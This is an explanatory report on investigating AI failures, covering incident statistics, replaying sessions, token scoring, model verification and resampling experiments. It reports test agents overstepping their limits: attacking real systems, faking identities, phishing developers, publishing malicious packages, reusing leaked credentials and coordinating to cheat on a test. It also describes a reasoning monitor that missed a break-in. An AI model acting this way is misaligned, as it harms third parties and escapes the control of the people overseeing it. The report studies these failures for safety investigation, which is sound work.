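The best remedy is to name the suspected group and then collect new evidence. If a third overdose happens on the same chip, the probability of that by chance is again 1 in 10,000, however investigators came to suspect the chip. Odds of 1 to 2 would become 5,000 to 1. The company should take the chip out of service and can collect the new evidence by running test cases on it.

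### Ten runs and 19 actions in the UK tests

In July 2026, AISI tested agents on a hacking exercise in which they had to find a protected piece of data inside a simulated network. It left the agents connected to the internet. A security alert led staff to one run in which an agent had attacked a real software project. They then reviewed all 122 runs and found unsanctioned actions in ten, including that one.

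Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to its model Mythos 5. AISI traced the other to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The five other models had no failures, but this is weak evidence about any one of them. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 28%, which is higher than the rate for Mythos 5.

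Fisher's exact test can check whether luck explains the difference between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It takes the ten bad runs as given and calculates how often dealing them out at random among the 78 runs would give Mythos 5 at least nine. On average, Mythos 5 would get 5.5. Writing C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n, the chance of nine or ten is

[C(43, 9) × C(35, 1) + C(43, 10)] ÷ C(78, 10) ≈ 0.017.

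That is the one-sided figure. Adding equally improbable results in which GPT-5.6 Sol does worse raises it to about 0.020.

This comparison relies on hindsight, since we singled out these two models only because they misbehaved. But if we compare Mythos 5 with all six other models together, the one-sided p-value falls to about 0.0003. Multiplying it by seven, a cautious correction for having picked the worst of seven models, gives only about 0.002.

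The more serious problem is that the test treats the runs as independent, and they were not. According to AISI, one agent posted messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge. It also left instructions for reusing its accounts, which later agents found and used. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that a Mythos 5 agent leaked its own GitHub credentials for others to find. The Record's *Anthropic AI agent faked identities, phished real developers* reports that an agent also wrote rules asking other agents to share any solutions.

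This happened across companies too. OpenAI (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left in public. Without the token, its run might have stayed within bounds. The count would then be nine bad runs against none, giving a figure of about 0.003, which is stronger evidence of a difference between the models. But GPT-5.6 Sol also made a server holding attack code reachable from the internet, which doesn't seem to have required the token, so the run might have counted as bad anyway.

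Dependence among the Mythos 5 runs has the opposite effect and weakens the evidence. If five of the nine went out of bounds only because of what earlier agents had left behind, the comparison would be four bad runs against one. That would give 0.25, which is hardly evidence. The behaviour probably didn't all spread from a single run, though, since iTnews reports that four Mythos 5 runs independently used public services to expose their attack tools to the internet.

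The prompts also varied between runs, and some mistakenly prohibited using the network needed for the intended solution. Mythos 5 received such a prompt in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of them, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). If GPT-5.6 Sol received fewer of these prompts, that may explain part of the difference. XenoSpectrum also warns against confusing these ten runs with the ten that contained unsanctioned actions. Someone who confused them might calculate a failure rate of 70% for Mythos 5 instead of 21%.

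A simulation gives a cleaner comparison because one agent can't leave accounts on the real internet for the next agent. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of samples, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 7%. The difference between the models looks real, even though the 0.017 from the original runs is not a reliable measure of it. The 60% rate also makes it hard to attribute what Mythos 5 did to one odd session.

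The 19 actions in AISI's catalogue are even less independent than the ten runs. AISI says they "clustered into a few connected behaviours", mostly from one agent's sustained effort. That agent created fake accounts, submitted malicious code and pressed a developer to approve it. Once the agent had set out to get its code accepted, each of these actions made the next more likely. Similarly, if a nurse asks the dosing assistant to repeat its answer and it returns 5 milligrams three times, investigators should count one failure.

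An attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, is a more extreme case. Greenblatt (2026) summarized an investigation by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents in separate test environments used an unsanctioned message board to help one another cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined the attack. If the agents had acted independently, we could estimate an attack rate of 58%, give or take three percentage points. But they all joined the same attack, so it counts as only one event when we estimate how often a new group of agents would start one.

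### Looking for failures that nobody reported

In the dosing case, investigators would also want to search for overdoses that nurses ignored without reporting.

Anthropic ran a search of this kind after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude had broken into a real organisation's systems. Four of the six runs hit the same organisation, so Anthropic counted three incidents. Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had detected the break-in.

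The review had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found another set of runs that had had internet access, and among them a fourth incident, from January. It then ran a much larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts. The first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and passed these to Claude for review. Anthropic reported that this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents involved seven runs in total.

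Six runs in 141,006 is a failure rate of about one in 23,500, while seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The wider search's rate is much lower because it included many transcripts that had nothing to do with hacking, where a break-in was much less likely. The narrower search's rate is a better guide to the risk in a hacking exercise with an open connection, though it still includes runs in which Claude may never have tried to use the internet.

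The Record reported that AISI had also begun to scan about 40,000 past test samples, while iTnews reported that the institute had already scanned that many.

### Correcting for what a scan misses

If a scan misses a fraction m of the failures, investigators can estimate the true number as

failures found ÷ (1 − m).

Suppose the hospitals scan all 10 million sessions and find eight tenfold errors. If the scan misses 20% of errors, there were probably about ten, or one in a million sessions. If it misses 60%, there were about 20. Missed errors also weaken the evidence from a scan that finds nothing, because they raise the upper limit from the rule of three to 3 ÷ [n × (1 − m)], where n is the number of sessions and m is the miss rate. If the scan misses half of all errors and finds none in 10 million sessions, the upper limit is six in 10 million.

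The miss rate, m, is hard to estimate. Anthropic's first review found three of the four incidents now known, which suggests a miss rate of 25%, but the real figure would be higher if there were other undiscovered incidents. Because the sample is only four incidents, the 95% interval for the share that the review could find runs from about 19% to 99%, so the three it found could represent a total of anywhere from three to about 15.

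The wider search found all four incidents, but a sample this small rules out only miss rates above 53%. Anthropic already knew about these four, and an unknown incident might look different.

Staff can estimate how often the first pass misses failures by planting artificial ones among the transcripts and counting how many it catches. If it catches all of 300, the miss rate for failures like those is probably below 1%. But the people who write the artificial failures can only imitate the kinds they have thought of. Checking a random sample of the transcripts that the first pass dismissed wouldn't help much, because there were about 472 million of them. If staff read 3,000 and found no break-ins, then by the rule of three, as many as one in 1,000 could still be a missed break-in, or 472,000 in total.

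A scan can also misjudge a transcript that contains a failure. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and found that the monitor would have missed Mythos 5's break-in. The monitor accepted Mythos 5's statement that its surroundings were simulated.

The hospitals also shouldn't rely on a fresh copy of the dosing assistant to check old sessions, since copies tend to make the same mistakes. The fresh copy could miss nearly every error caused by a decimal comma while catching most of the others, and an average miss rate wouldn't correct for that. They would do better to start with a check that doesn't use the model, such as comparing every dose it returned with the usual maximum for that drug.

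## Replaying the failed session

If the company saved the fatal session, investigators can replay it by running the model again on the recorded context. They can then see whether a copy on healthy hardware also returns 5 milligrams, and how often.

### What an exact replay needs

An exact replay has to reproduce everything that could have affected the answer:

| What to reproduce | How the answer could change without it |
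|---|---|
| The weights, in the same number format | A retrained or compressed version may read decimal commas differently |
| The full context | A missing system prompt, summary or saved memory may have caused the mistake |
| The sampling settings and random seed | The sampler may pick a different token from the same probabilities |
| The software versions and the type of chip | Each combination rounds numbers slightly differently |
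| The number of chips sharing the work, and the number of requests they processed together | Both can affect rounding |
| The tool results | The database may have changed since |

The random seed is the number that starts the sampler's random number generator. With the same seed and the same probabilities, the sampler makes the same picks.

Investigators can replay the failed session on another chip of the same type as the original. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) ran open models on NVIDIA chips with the software, number format and batch fixed, and the results matched to the last bit, even across different chips of the same type. If the original chip is still available and gives different results from the others under the same conditions, it is probably faulty.

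Investigators should give the replayed copy the tool results saved from the failed session, because a new lookup may return different data. Suppose the hospital corrected the patient's record after the death, changing "0,5 mg" to "0.5 mg". If the copy looks up the record again, it reads the corrected version and gets the dose right. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that rerunning an agent against changed data tests something different from rerunning it against a saved response.

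Tools can also have hidden state. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, replayed 71 failed agent runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the code the agents had written, so the model couldn't have caused any differences. With the documented settings restored, only 42 runs matched the originals on printed output, database changes and test results. When they also reset the environment's random number generator before each step, 68 matched. Most of the extra mismatches without this reset were only in the printed output, but an agent reads that output, so they could still change what it does next.

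For a long agent session, investigators can replay the model's recorded responses and let it choose again only at the step they are studying. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) sets out the requirements. The starting conditions and code have to be the same, and the surrounding software has to behave the same way given the same inputs, though the model itself doesn't have to be deterministic. The record has to include every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affected the agent, and the replay has to match each recorded result to the request it originally answered.

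### Why the same input can give different answers

Temperature controls how random a model's sampling is. Even at a temperature of zero, which removes that randomness, identical inputs often give different answers because rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic can vary between runs.

The order in which a computer adds numbers can change the result, because the computer may round after each step. For example, if a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,230 + 4 + 4 from left to right, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230 twice and ends with 1,230. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds up to 1,240. A language model does an enormous number of such sums for each token.

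The order depends on how busy the server is. Chips process many customers' requests together in a batch, and the software splits up the sums in whichever way is fastest for that batch size. In a simple example from *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a chip handling one request might add a + b and c + d separately and then combine the results, while a chip handling four requests might add all four numbers in sequence. So the nurse's answer could depend slightly on how many other people were using the assistant at that moment.

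The text of the other requests usually doesn't affect the result, and in Cankaya's tests it never did. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) warn in *DiFR* of a possible exception in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few parts of the network. The choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch. If it does, investigators might need other customers' data for an exact replay.

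Researchers at the AI company Thinking Machines measured the effect in 2025. They asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

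If "New York City" had been the fatal answer, an investigator who replayed the session ten times would have had about a 92% chance of never seeing it.

The researchers then replaced the relevant parts of the software with batch-invariant versions, which add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were identical.

Rounding matters mainly when two tokens are nearly tied. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) compared answers that a smaller model gave alone with answers it gave on a busy server. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, but after that the answers quickly diverged. If "0.5" and "5" were nearly tied in the dosing case, rounding on a busy server could have changed which one the model produced. All the copies would still share the flaw, since a model that gives a correct dose and a tenfold overdose nearly equal probability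 is dangerous on any server.

### What consistent answers cost

Batch-invariant software is slower than ordinary software. In Thinking Machines' test, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with ordinary software and 42 seconds with the improved batch-invariant version. Gond and colleagues found that when one request out of 11 needed a consistent answer, the server software SGLang slowed down all 11, and total output fell by 56%. Zhao and colleagues measured losses of up to 74%.

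Engineers have since found ways to get identical answers with less computing. Gond and colleagues' system generates tokens the usual way, rechecks them in fixed-size blocks and regenerates any that differ. It does this only for requests that need it, so a company could use it for questions about drug doses but not for requests for poems. Zhao and colleagues process each prompt separately, then pad every batch to the same size while the model generates its answers. Their method produced 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant software, but they promise identical answers only on the same hardware and software versions.

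Investigators should also test a "deterministic" setting before relying on it. *Vosti* (Qin, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and vLLM, another popular server program. With the small model Gemma3-4B, all four set-ups produced mismatches. One vLLM set-up matched in only 5 of 384 comparisons between a model writing an answer and the same model reading that answer back. The mismatches could be as small as a single bit, so many would never change a token. The researchers' own server program passed all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, though it is slower than the ordinary modes.

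Cankaya suggests that companies keep their fast software and record the batch size, a single whole number, at each step. Someone replaying the session can then use the same batch sizes and get the same rounding. This fails for a few programs that add numbers in whatever order parallel calculations finish, a problem Cankaya found only in some models with weights compressed to integers.

Hospitals that reach the model through a company's service control none of this. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) notes that some current models may not even accept a temperature setting. It reports how often a replayed action matches the original and does not claim an exact replay. Outside investigators would usually have to rely on such rates too.

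### Fails every time, sometimes or never

Suppose investigators replay the dosing session 1,000 times on healthy hardware, with a new random seed each time.

If the model returns 5 milligrams all 1,000 times, the recorded context and the weights are enough to cause the overdose. The failure rate for this context is above about 99.7%, and a bad chip isn't needed to explain the death. But this holds only if the replay excludes other possible causes. A replay will also return the wrong dose if it uses weights that an intruder altered or runs through the same faulty server software. Investigators should therefore use weights from a trusted copy and, if they can, different server software.

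If the model returns 5 milligrams 30 times, the overdose rate for this context is about 3%, with a 95% interval of roughly 2% to 4%. This patient got the wrong dose by chance, but the context had already made the overdose about 300,000 times as likely as the one-in-10-million average. Something in the context is a trigger, and investigators can look for it by changing the record and running it again.

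If the model never returns 5 milligrams in 1,000 replays, investigators still can't rule out the weights and blame the hardware. By the rule of three, that result only shows that the failure rate for this context is probably below 0.3%. If the true rate were one in a million, 1,000 replays would have about a 0.1% chance of producing even one overdose, and investigators would need about 3 million replays for a 95% chance.

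### Scoring the recorded tokens

To find out faster how likely the overdose was, investigators can give clean weights the recorded context together with the failed copy's answer. At each position, the model computes the probabilities for the next token, given everything before it, and investigators look up the probability of the token that the failed copy chose. They can measure the probability of a one-in-a-million answer without waiting for the model to produce it.

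Replaying the session takes one pass through the text. Reading text is faster than writing it because the chip can process all the tokens at once. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) puts the difference at three to ten times.

Investigators also need to know which tokens the sampler was allowed to pick. Many samplers have a setting called top-p. At a top-p of 0.95, the sampler keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it needs to reach a combined probability of 95%. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, such as the top 50.

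In the dosing case, suppose the failed copy wrote "Give 5 mg" and should have written "Give 0.5 mg". The token that matters is the one after "Give", where the copy wrote "5" and not "0". Here are some results that investigators might get at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities as they are:

| Clean probability of "0" | Clean probability of "5" | Top-p | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
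| 3% | 96% | 0.95 | The sampler keeps only "5", so every copy would have made the mistake |
| 90% | 9% | 0.95 | The sampler keeps both, so about one copy in 11 would have made the mistake |
| 99.99% | 0.0001% | 1 (keeps everything) | Chance could have caused it, at one in a million |
| 99.99% | 0.0001% | 0.95 | The sampler keeps only "0", so chance could not have caused it |

The last two rows have the same probabilities, and 1,000 replays would almost certainly produce no overdoses for either. But in the last row, the sampler could not have picked "5" if everything had worked as recorded. The remaining possible causes are a hardware or serving fault, tampering, or an input missing from the record.

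A broken sampler is one such fault. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service in 2025 that systematically stopped the sampler from choosing the most probable tokens. It went undetected for weeks, and some users who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters in reply. A bug like that could have excluded "0" in the dosing case even though the weights made it by far the most probable token.

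In the third row, investigators have to compare chance with the alternatives. Suppose a fault would produce this exact error in one session in a billion. A one-in-a-million draw would then be a 1,000 times likelier explanation than the fault. If the clean probability of "5" had been one in a trillion, the fault would be 1,000 times likelier.

Scoring only the dose can mislead investigators, because the decisive mistake may come earlier. If the copy first wrote in its chain of thought that "0,5 mg" meant 5 mg, the "5" in the final answer would have a high probability because it follows from that earlier mistake. Investigators should look for the earliest improbable token that led to the wrong dose, which they can do only if the company saved the chain of thought. They should also add up the probabilities of different wordings of the same mistake, since "Give 5.0 mg" and "The dose is 5 mg"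 would have been just as deadly.

Rounding differences can also make a replay misleading. If clean weights give "0" a probability of 95.2% and "5" a probability of 4%, the sampler keeps only "0", because "0" alone exceeds the 95% cutoff. But slightly different rounding on the original server could have brought "0" below 95%, and the sampler would have kept "5" as well. If "0" has a probability of 99.99%, ordinary rounding differences are far too small to bring it below the cutoff.

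Such borderline cases are common enough to matter. In Rinberg and colleagues' tests with a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, about 0.1% of correctly sampled tokens got the most suspicious possible score. At that rate, a 500-token answer would have about a 39% chance of containing at least one such token. Rinberg and colleagues therefore also check how highly the model ranked the token before any filtering. An investigator should worry much more about a token far outside the limit than about one just outside it.

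### What the random seed adds

If the company recorded the seed, investigators can often settle whether it was chance, even when the sampler was allowed to pick any token.

Many servers sample with the Gumbel-max method, which adds a random number to the model's score for each token and picks the token with the highest total. At temperature 1, a token that is a million times as probable as another has a score about 13.8 higher (the natural logarithm of a million). In the third row of the table, the sampler could therefore pick "5" only if it added at least 13.8 more to the score for "5" than to the score for "0".

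With the seed, investigators can regenerate the same random numbers. If they get 0.4 for "0" and 15.2 for "5", the difference is 14.8, so "5" wins by 1.0. In that case, the patient died because of an extremely unlucky draw from a model working as designed. If they instead get 0.4 and 1.1, "0" should have won by 13.1. Rounding can't plausibly account for a difference that large, so something else went wrong.

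Karvonen and colleagues use these gaps to check a company's output. When they replayed correctly generated text with the same seed, more than 98% of the tokens matched exactly, and where tokens differed, usually only two or three were possible. A token that the sampler should have filtered out gets an infinite score, which they cap so that one such token doesn't dominate the average.

### Checking that the output came from the stated model

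Researchers have mostly developed these checks to catch companies that secretly serve a cheaper model or a compressed version of the one they advertise. The checks can also help investigate a death, because investigators need to confirm that the hospital was using the model they are testing.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) saves a small fingerprint of the model's internal calculations as it writes. The fingerprint covers the 128 largest values in the last layer and takes up 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. An investigator runs the model over the same text and compares the new calculations with the fingerprint. In the paper's tests, the method caught every change of model, altered prompt and switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers that it was meant to catch, and raised no false alarms, even across different chips.

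Minor prompt edits, slight retraining and a switch to 8-bit numbers are harder for the fingerprinting method to detect. It also can't check the sampler, because it shows only that the model could have processed this text, not that the model generated it. It takes a fingerprint only once every 32 tokens, so it could miss a brief fault that affected a single token.

Karvonen and colleagues' token scores check the sampler. With 300 tokens, the scores distinguished a model compressed to 4-bit numbers from the original almost perfectly, at above 0.999 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Smaller changes took more tokens to detect, typically 1,000 to 5,000 when the model's working memory of the context was stored in 8-bit numbers. The researchers tuned all these tests for a false alarm rate of at most 1%. They also tried fingerprints of the model's internal calculations, which needed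 only two tokens to detect the 4-bit model.

A dosing answer might be only 50 tokens long, so token scores usually couldn't show that the model was slightly misconfigured in that one session. Investigators could instead pool sessions the same server handled around the time of the death. A persistent problem would show up in the pool, though a one-off error probably wouldn't. The gap of 13 at the fatal token, however, is suspicious on its own.

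Both methods need the weights, so a hospital that uses a company's closed model can't run them without the company's help. It could instead compare many answers from the service with many from a reference copy. According to *From Models to Services* (2026), a test of this kind detected distortions 77.4% of the time in the median case, using about ten answers per prompt. Without a reference copy, the hospital can only compare the service's current answers with its past ones. That might show that the model changed after the death, but it can't show that the company was serving the right model before.

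*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) tries to get around this with cryptographic proofs. The company publishes a sealed fingerprint of its model's weights and settings, and can then prove that a response is consistent with them without revealing them. In calibration tests, the checks rejected none of about 3.8 million genuine pieces of computation. Making a proof is still slow, taking about seven and a half minutes of chip time for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters.

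Song's system is also poorly suited to catching a single fatal error. To keep the proofs practical, it checks only a random sample of the computation, and its default settings guarantee detection only when at least half of the computation or half of the tokens are wrong. The company could have a valid proof for a 50-token dosing answer even though the "5" was wrong.

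## Editing the session to find which input or memory mattered

If the dosing assistant returns 5 milligrams in 3% of 1,000 replays, the trigger could be in the patient's record, the system prompt, the running summary of the night's work or the nurse's question. To find out which, investigators can use a method called resampling, in which they cut the session's transcript at some point before the failure, change one thing, let the model continue many times, and compare the failure rates with and without the change.

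### A resampling test on the dosing case

If investigators suspect the decimal comma, they can change "0,5 mg" to "0.5 mg", leave everything else the same and draw another 1,000 continuations. If none contains the overdose, the comma almost certainly mattered, because at a 3% failure rate the chance of no overdose in 1,000 continuations is less than one in a trillion.

The decimal comma may not have mattered for the reason investigators think, though. Almost any edit can change some answers, so they should also try one that ought to be irrelevant, such as reformatting the patient's address. If that also brings the overdose rate to zero, the comma isn't special. Next, they can put a decimal comma into other patients' records. If overdoses appear there too, the problem extends well beyond this session.

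Smaller effects need more samples. To have an 80% chance of telling a 3% failure rate from a 1.5% one, investigators need about 1,500 continuations of each version. For very rare errors, it's quicker to compare the probability the model gives to the token "5" in the original and edited contexts.

It also matters where they cut. Suppose the copy worked out the dose in its chain of thought, and investigators draw continuations from three places:

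| The model continues from just after | Continuations with the overdose |
|---|---|
| The patient's record | 3% |
| The words "The record lists 0,5 mg" | 3% |
| The words "which is 5 mg" | 99% |

The copy made its mistake in the last few words. If investigators cut the session after those words and then corrected the comma in the record, the rate might hardly change, because the copy would still read its own statement that the dose was 5 mg. Investigators could then wrongly conclude that the comma didn't matter. To test an input, they have to cut the session before the model acts on it or remove the later text that depends on it.

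### Testing an input and testing session state

An unusual input is a single item that investigators can rewrite. Session state has several parts, and each needs its own edit:

| Suspect | Edit | Result that would implicate it |
|---|---|---|
| One message, record or tool result | Rewrite it in the usual form and keep the rest | Fewer failures |
| The long history | Give a fresh copy the same record and question without the earlier conversation | Fewer failures, even with the same record |
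| Saved memory | Remove or correct one note at a time | Fewer failures without one particular note |
| An automatic summary | Correct one line, or put back the text that the summary replaced | Fewer failures with the correct information |
| An old instruction that the model has stopped following | Repeat it at the end of the context | Fewer failures after the reminder |

If the running summary still gave the previous patient's weight of 70 kilograms, investigators could change it to the baby's 7 kilograms and see whether the dose came out right. They could also put the email assistant's lost instruction not to delete anything back into its summary and see whether the assistant still deleted emails.

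An input and a piece of session state may also cause harm only when both are present. For example, the model might misread the comma in 3% of continuations when the summary is full of whole-number doses, and almost never otherwise. Correcting either the comma or the summary would then prevent nearly all the overdoses, so investigators who tested only the comma would miss the summary's role. They need to test the session with both present, with each one alone, and with neither.

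### Evidence changed what Mythos 5 said but not what it did

Anthropic used resampling to investigate break-ins its models committed during cyber tests. In the most serious one, Mythos 5 was told in its prompt to attack a fictional company and that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the internet open. Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software is installed, and 15 outside systems installed it.

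Mythos 5 kept writing in its chain of thought that the internet around it was simulated. Anthropic's first report, in July, concluded that Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (Axios, 2026) repeated this explanation for Mythos 5. If the explanation is right, the false statement in the prompt largely caused the attack, and good evidence that the target was real should have stopped it.

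Anthropic's September study tested this at two early points in a session of nearly 1,900 actions. At action 58, Mythos 5 was exploring what it could reach, and at action 67 it was about to commit to publishing the package. Researchers edited the session before each point to suggest that the network was either real or simulated, then let the model continue for five turns, each a round of reasoning and action.

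At action 67, evidence of a real network raised how often Mythos 5 wrote that the target might be real, from about 11% of continuations to 88%. But it acted outside the test network in about 45% of continuations, whichever evidence it had read. At action 58, it acted outside the test network in roughly 74% to 89% of continuations, again with no clear difference between the versions. In one continuation, it wrote, "looks like the real index… or a very complete simulation… proceeding regardless".

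Researchers then made a blunter edit, adding a line stating that the address was a live host on the public internet, not a replica. With that line added, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, though in 22% of continuations it looked for a simulated way to upload it.

So a mistaken belief can't be the whole explanation. Mythos 5 avoided a target when the context left no doubt that it was real, but not when it only strongly suspected so. Correcting the false sentence in the prompt might have prevented this attack, but it would not have fixed the model's tendency to continue after writing that its target may be real.

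Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during a similar test, and the same sort of experiment pointed to a different cause. It had written openly that the company was real, but it assumed that the exercise covered the company, whose name nearly matched that of the fictional target. Researchers tried edits about both reality and permission:

| Edit to Opus 4.7's session | Continuations that used the real site at all | Continuations that tried to alter it, scan it or bypass its login |
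|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the site forbidding access | 23% | 2% |
| A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already accepted that the company was real, so more evidence of this made little difference, but evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference. Someone who read only the lists of the two copies' actions would see both breaking into real systems and might suggest the same remedy for both.

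### A reminder that wore off in three turns

The history of the session also affected what Mythos 5 did. At points near the harmful actions, Anthropic's researchers inserted a reminder that only systems named in the task were in scope. When the reminder was the last thing in the context, Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of continuations. It stopped in 55% when one turn of the original session followed the reminder, 45% when two turns did, and 40% when three did. Without a reminder, it never stopped. The researchers suspect a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action mainly because it has already begun it. They saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 incident and in a third incident.

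The drop from 90% to 40% probably overstates how fast a real reminder would wear off. When researchers insert a reminder three turns back, the recorded turns after it come from a copy that never received it. In the edited session, that copy seems to ignore the reminder three times in a row, and the model may be following that example. In a real session, a copy that received the reminder would usually have stopped at once. Investigators could separate the effect of the example from the effect of distance by putting three harmless turns after the reminder.

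XenoSpectrum's summary of the October analyses of the UK incident describes a similar pattern, in which recognising harm early reduced attacks, but attacks almost never stopped once they had begun.

In another experiment, Anthropic removed the session history and showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, asking whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be real. During the session, Mythos 5 had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It treated the results as part of a simulation 72% of the time and took no position 27% of the time.

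Some of this gap comes from how the researchers measured it. They asked the separate copies a direct question, while nobody had asked the original copy anything. The original had also read a prompt saying it had no internet access, which was a legitimate reason to expect a simulation. But these differences don't explain the whole gap. If 79% of the results looked real on their own and the original copy treated 72% as simulated, the two judgements must have conflicted for at least about half of the results. A sensible reader should have begun to doubt the prompt long before seeing that many conflicts.

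The researchers also paused the session at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of answers. By action 250, that share had fallen to about 15%. At about action 870, the software first replaced the older context with an automatic summary. The share then dropped to nearly zero and stayed there while Mythos 5 published the package. After a second summary, at about action 1,690, the share jumped to about 40%.

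These jumps suggest that the summaries mattered, perhaps because each one kept some doubts and dropped others. Investigators would have to edit the summaries to confirm this.

### The UK institute edits the summary

Järviniemi and colleagues did this for the most serious run in AISI's own incident, in which Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real developer's project. When AISI disclosed the incident in August, its researchers were not yet sure how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

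The researchers condensed the session into an automatic summary at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code. They wrote 16 edits that made it clearer that the developer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. In one edit, for example, they stated that the developer's accounts were older than the exercise, and in another that the attack would have consequences for real people. They then let the model resume work for up to 50 turns, with another system inventing the results of its tool calls so that nothing could reach the internet. They ran 25 continuations with no edits, 25 with two edits chosen at random, 25 with four, and so on up to all 16.

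With all 16 edits in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 continuations. By the same calculation as the rule of three, the true rate in this set-up is probably above 89%. When the researchers asked it directly about the developer in separate runs, it took about four edits on average before the model said, more often than not, that attacking would be out of scope and would harm a real person. As in Anthropic's experiment, the evidence changed what the model said but not what it did.

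The researchers then added a section to the summary, headed with the words "DO NOT ATTACK", saying that the developer was out of scope. Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 continuations (12%, with a 95% interval from about 3% to 31%). That rate is alarming given an explicit prohibition, but the prohibition stopped most of the attacks, which 16 pieces of evidence had not. An explicit instruction had more effect on Mythos 5, as it did on Opus 4.7, than facts from which the model could have worked out what not to do.

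Even after all 16 edits, the summary contained a ranked list of next steps that included the attack. This probably raised the attack rate, because a model that resumes from a summary would normally treat such a list as its plan. The experiment shows that Mythos 5 didn't abandon an inherited plan when the facts given alongside it made the plan unacceptable, but not how often it would have formed the plan if it had known those facts from the start.

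The experiment also didn't test one obvious possible cause, the wording of the original summary. The summary called the developers "personas" and used the word "sim", which made Mythos 5's guess look like an established fact. The researchers replaced this wording with neutral terms in every version, including the one with no other edits, so they never measured its effect. The attack continued without the wording, but the wording may still have made Mythos 5 more confident in the original session. To find out, the researchers would have to run the same summary with "personas" and with "people" and compare the results.

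They chose the smaller sets of edits at random and averaged the results, so they also can't say which edit changed the model's answers most. That was reasonable, since they were asking how much evidence Mythos 5 needed. Hospital investigators who wanted to know which line to fix would have to test each line separately.

### The copy that stopped by itself

A good decision can also be luck, though investigators are less likely to question it. In another incident Anthropic studied, an internal research model lost contact with its assigned target when the test environment shut the target down. The model went looking for it and broke into the systems of an unrelated third party. More than 400 actions later, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it out of scope and stopped.

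Anthropic's researchers returned to the moment when the model stopped its attack and let it continue from there many times, for up to ten actions each time. It stopped in only 5.5% of these continuations, even though the original transcript reads as if the model attacked by mistake and stopped when it learned the truth.

The company's name did matter. When researchers replaced it with a fictitious one, the model never stopped. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves. The model stopped every time if the opening said that the situation was real, and never if it said that the internet was simulated. With a neutral opening, the model stopped 14% of the time. That is higher than the 5.5% without a written opening, so writing any opening may have some effect, but not enough to explain a jump to 100%.

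If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, half of all copies would stop within about 120 actions. But a copy that has just produced reasons to continue may be likely to continue again, in which case most copies might never stop. Anthropic's researchers say they don't know which is closer to the truth. Running the continuations for longer would help settle it.

Another edit suggested a practical remedy, which is to give the model an accepted way to quit. The researchers told the model that it could end the session with a certain command, without penalty, if a fault had made the task impossible and it gave a good reason. The model gave up within four turns every time when it started from the point where it discovered that its target had gone. It gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time when it started from the later point where it was debating whether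 the internet was real. The lack of this option therefore seems to have contributed to the break-in, and the offer worked much better before the model had begun looking for another way to finish.

### How far to trust the model's own explanation
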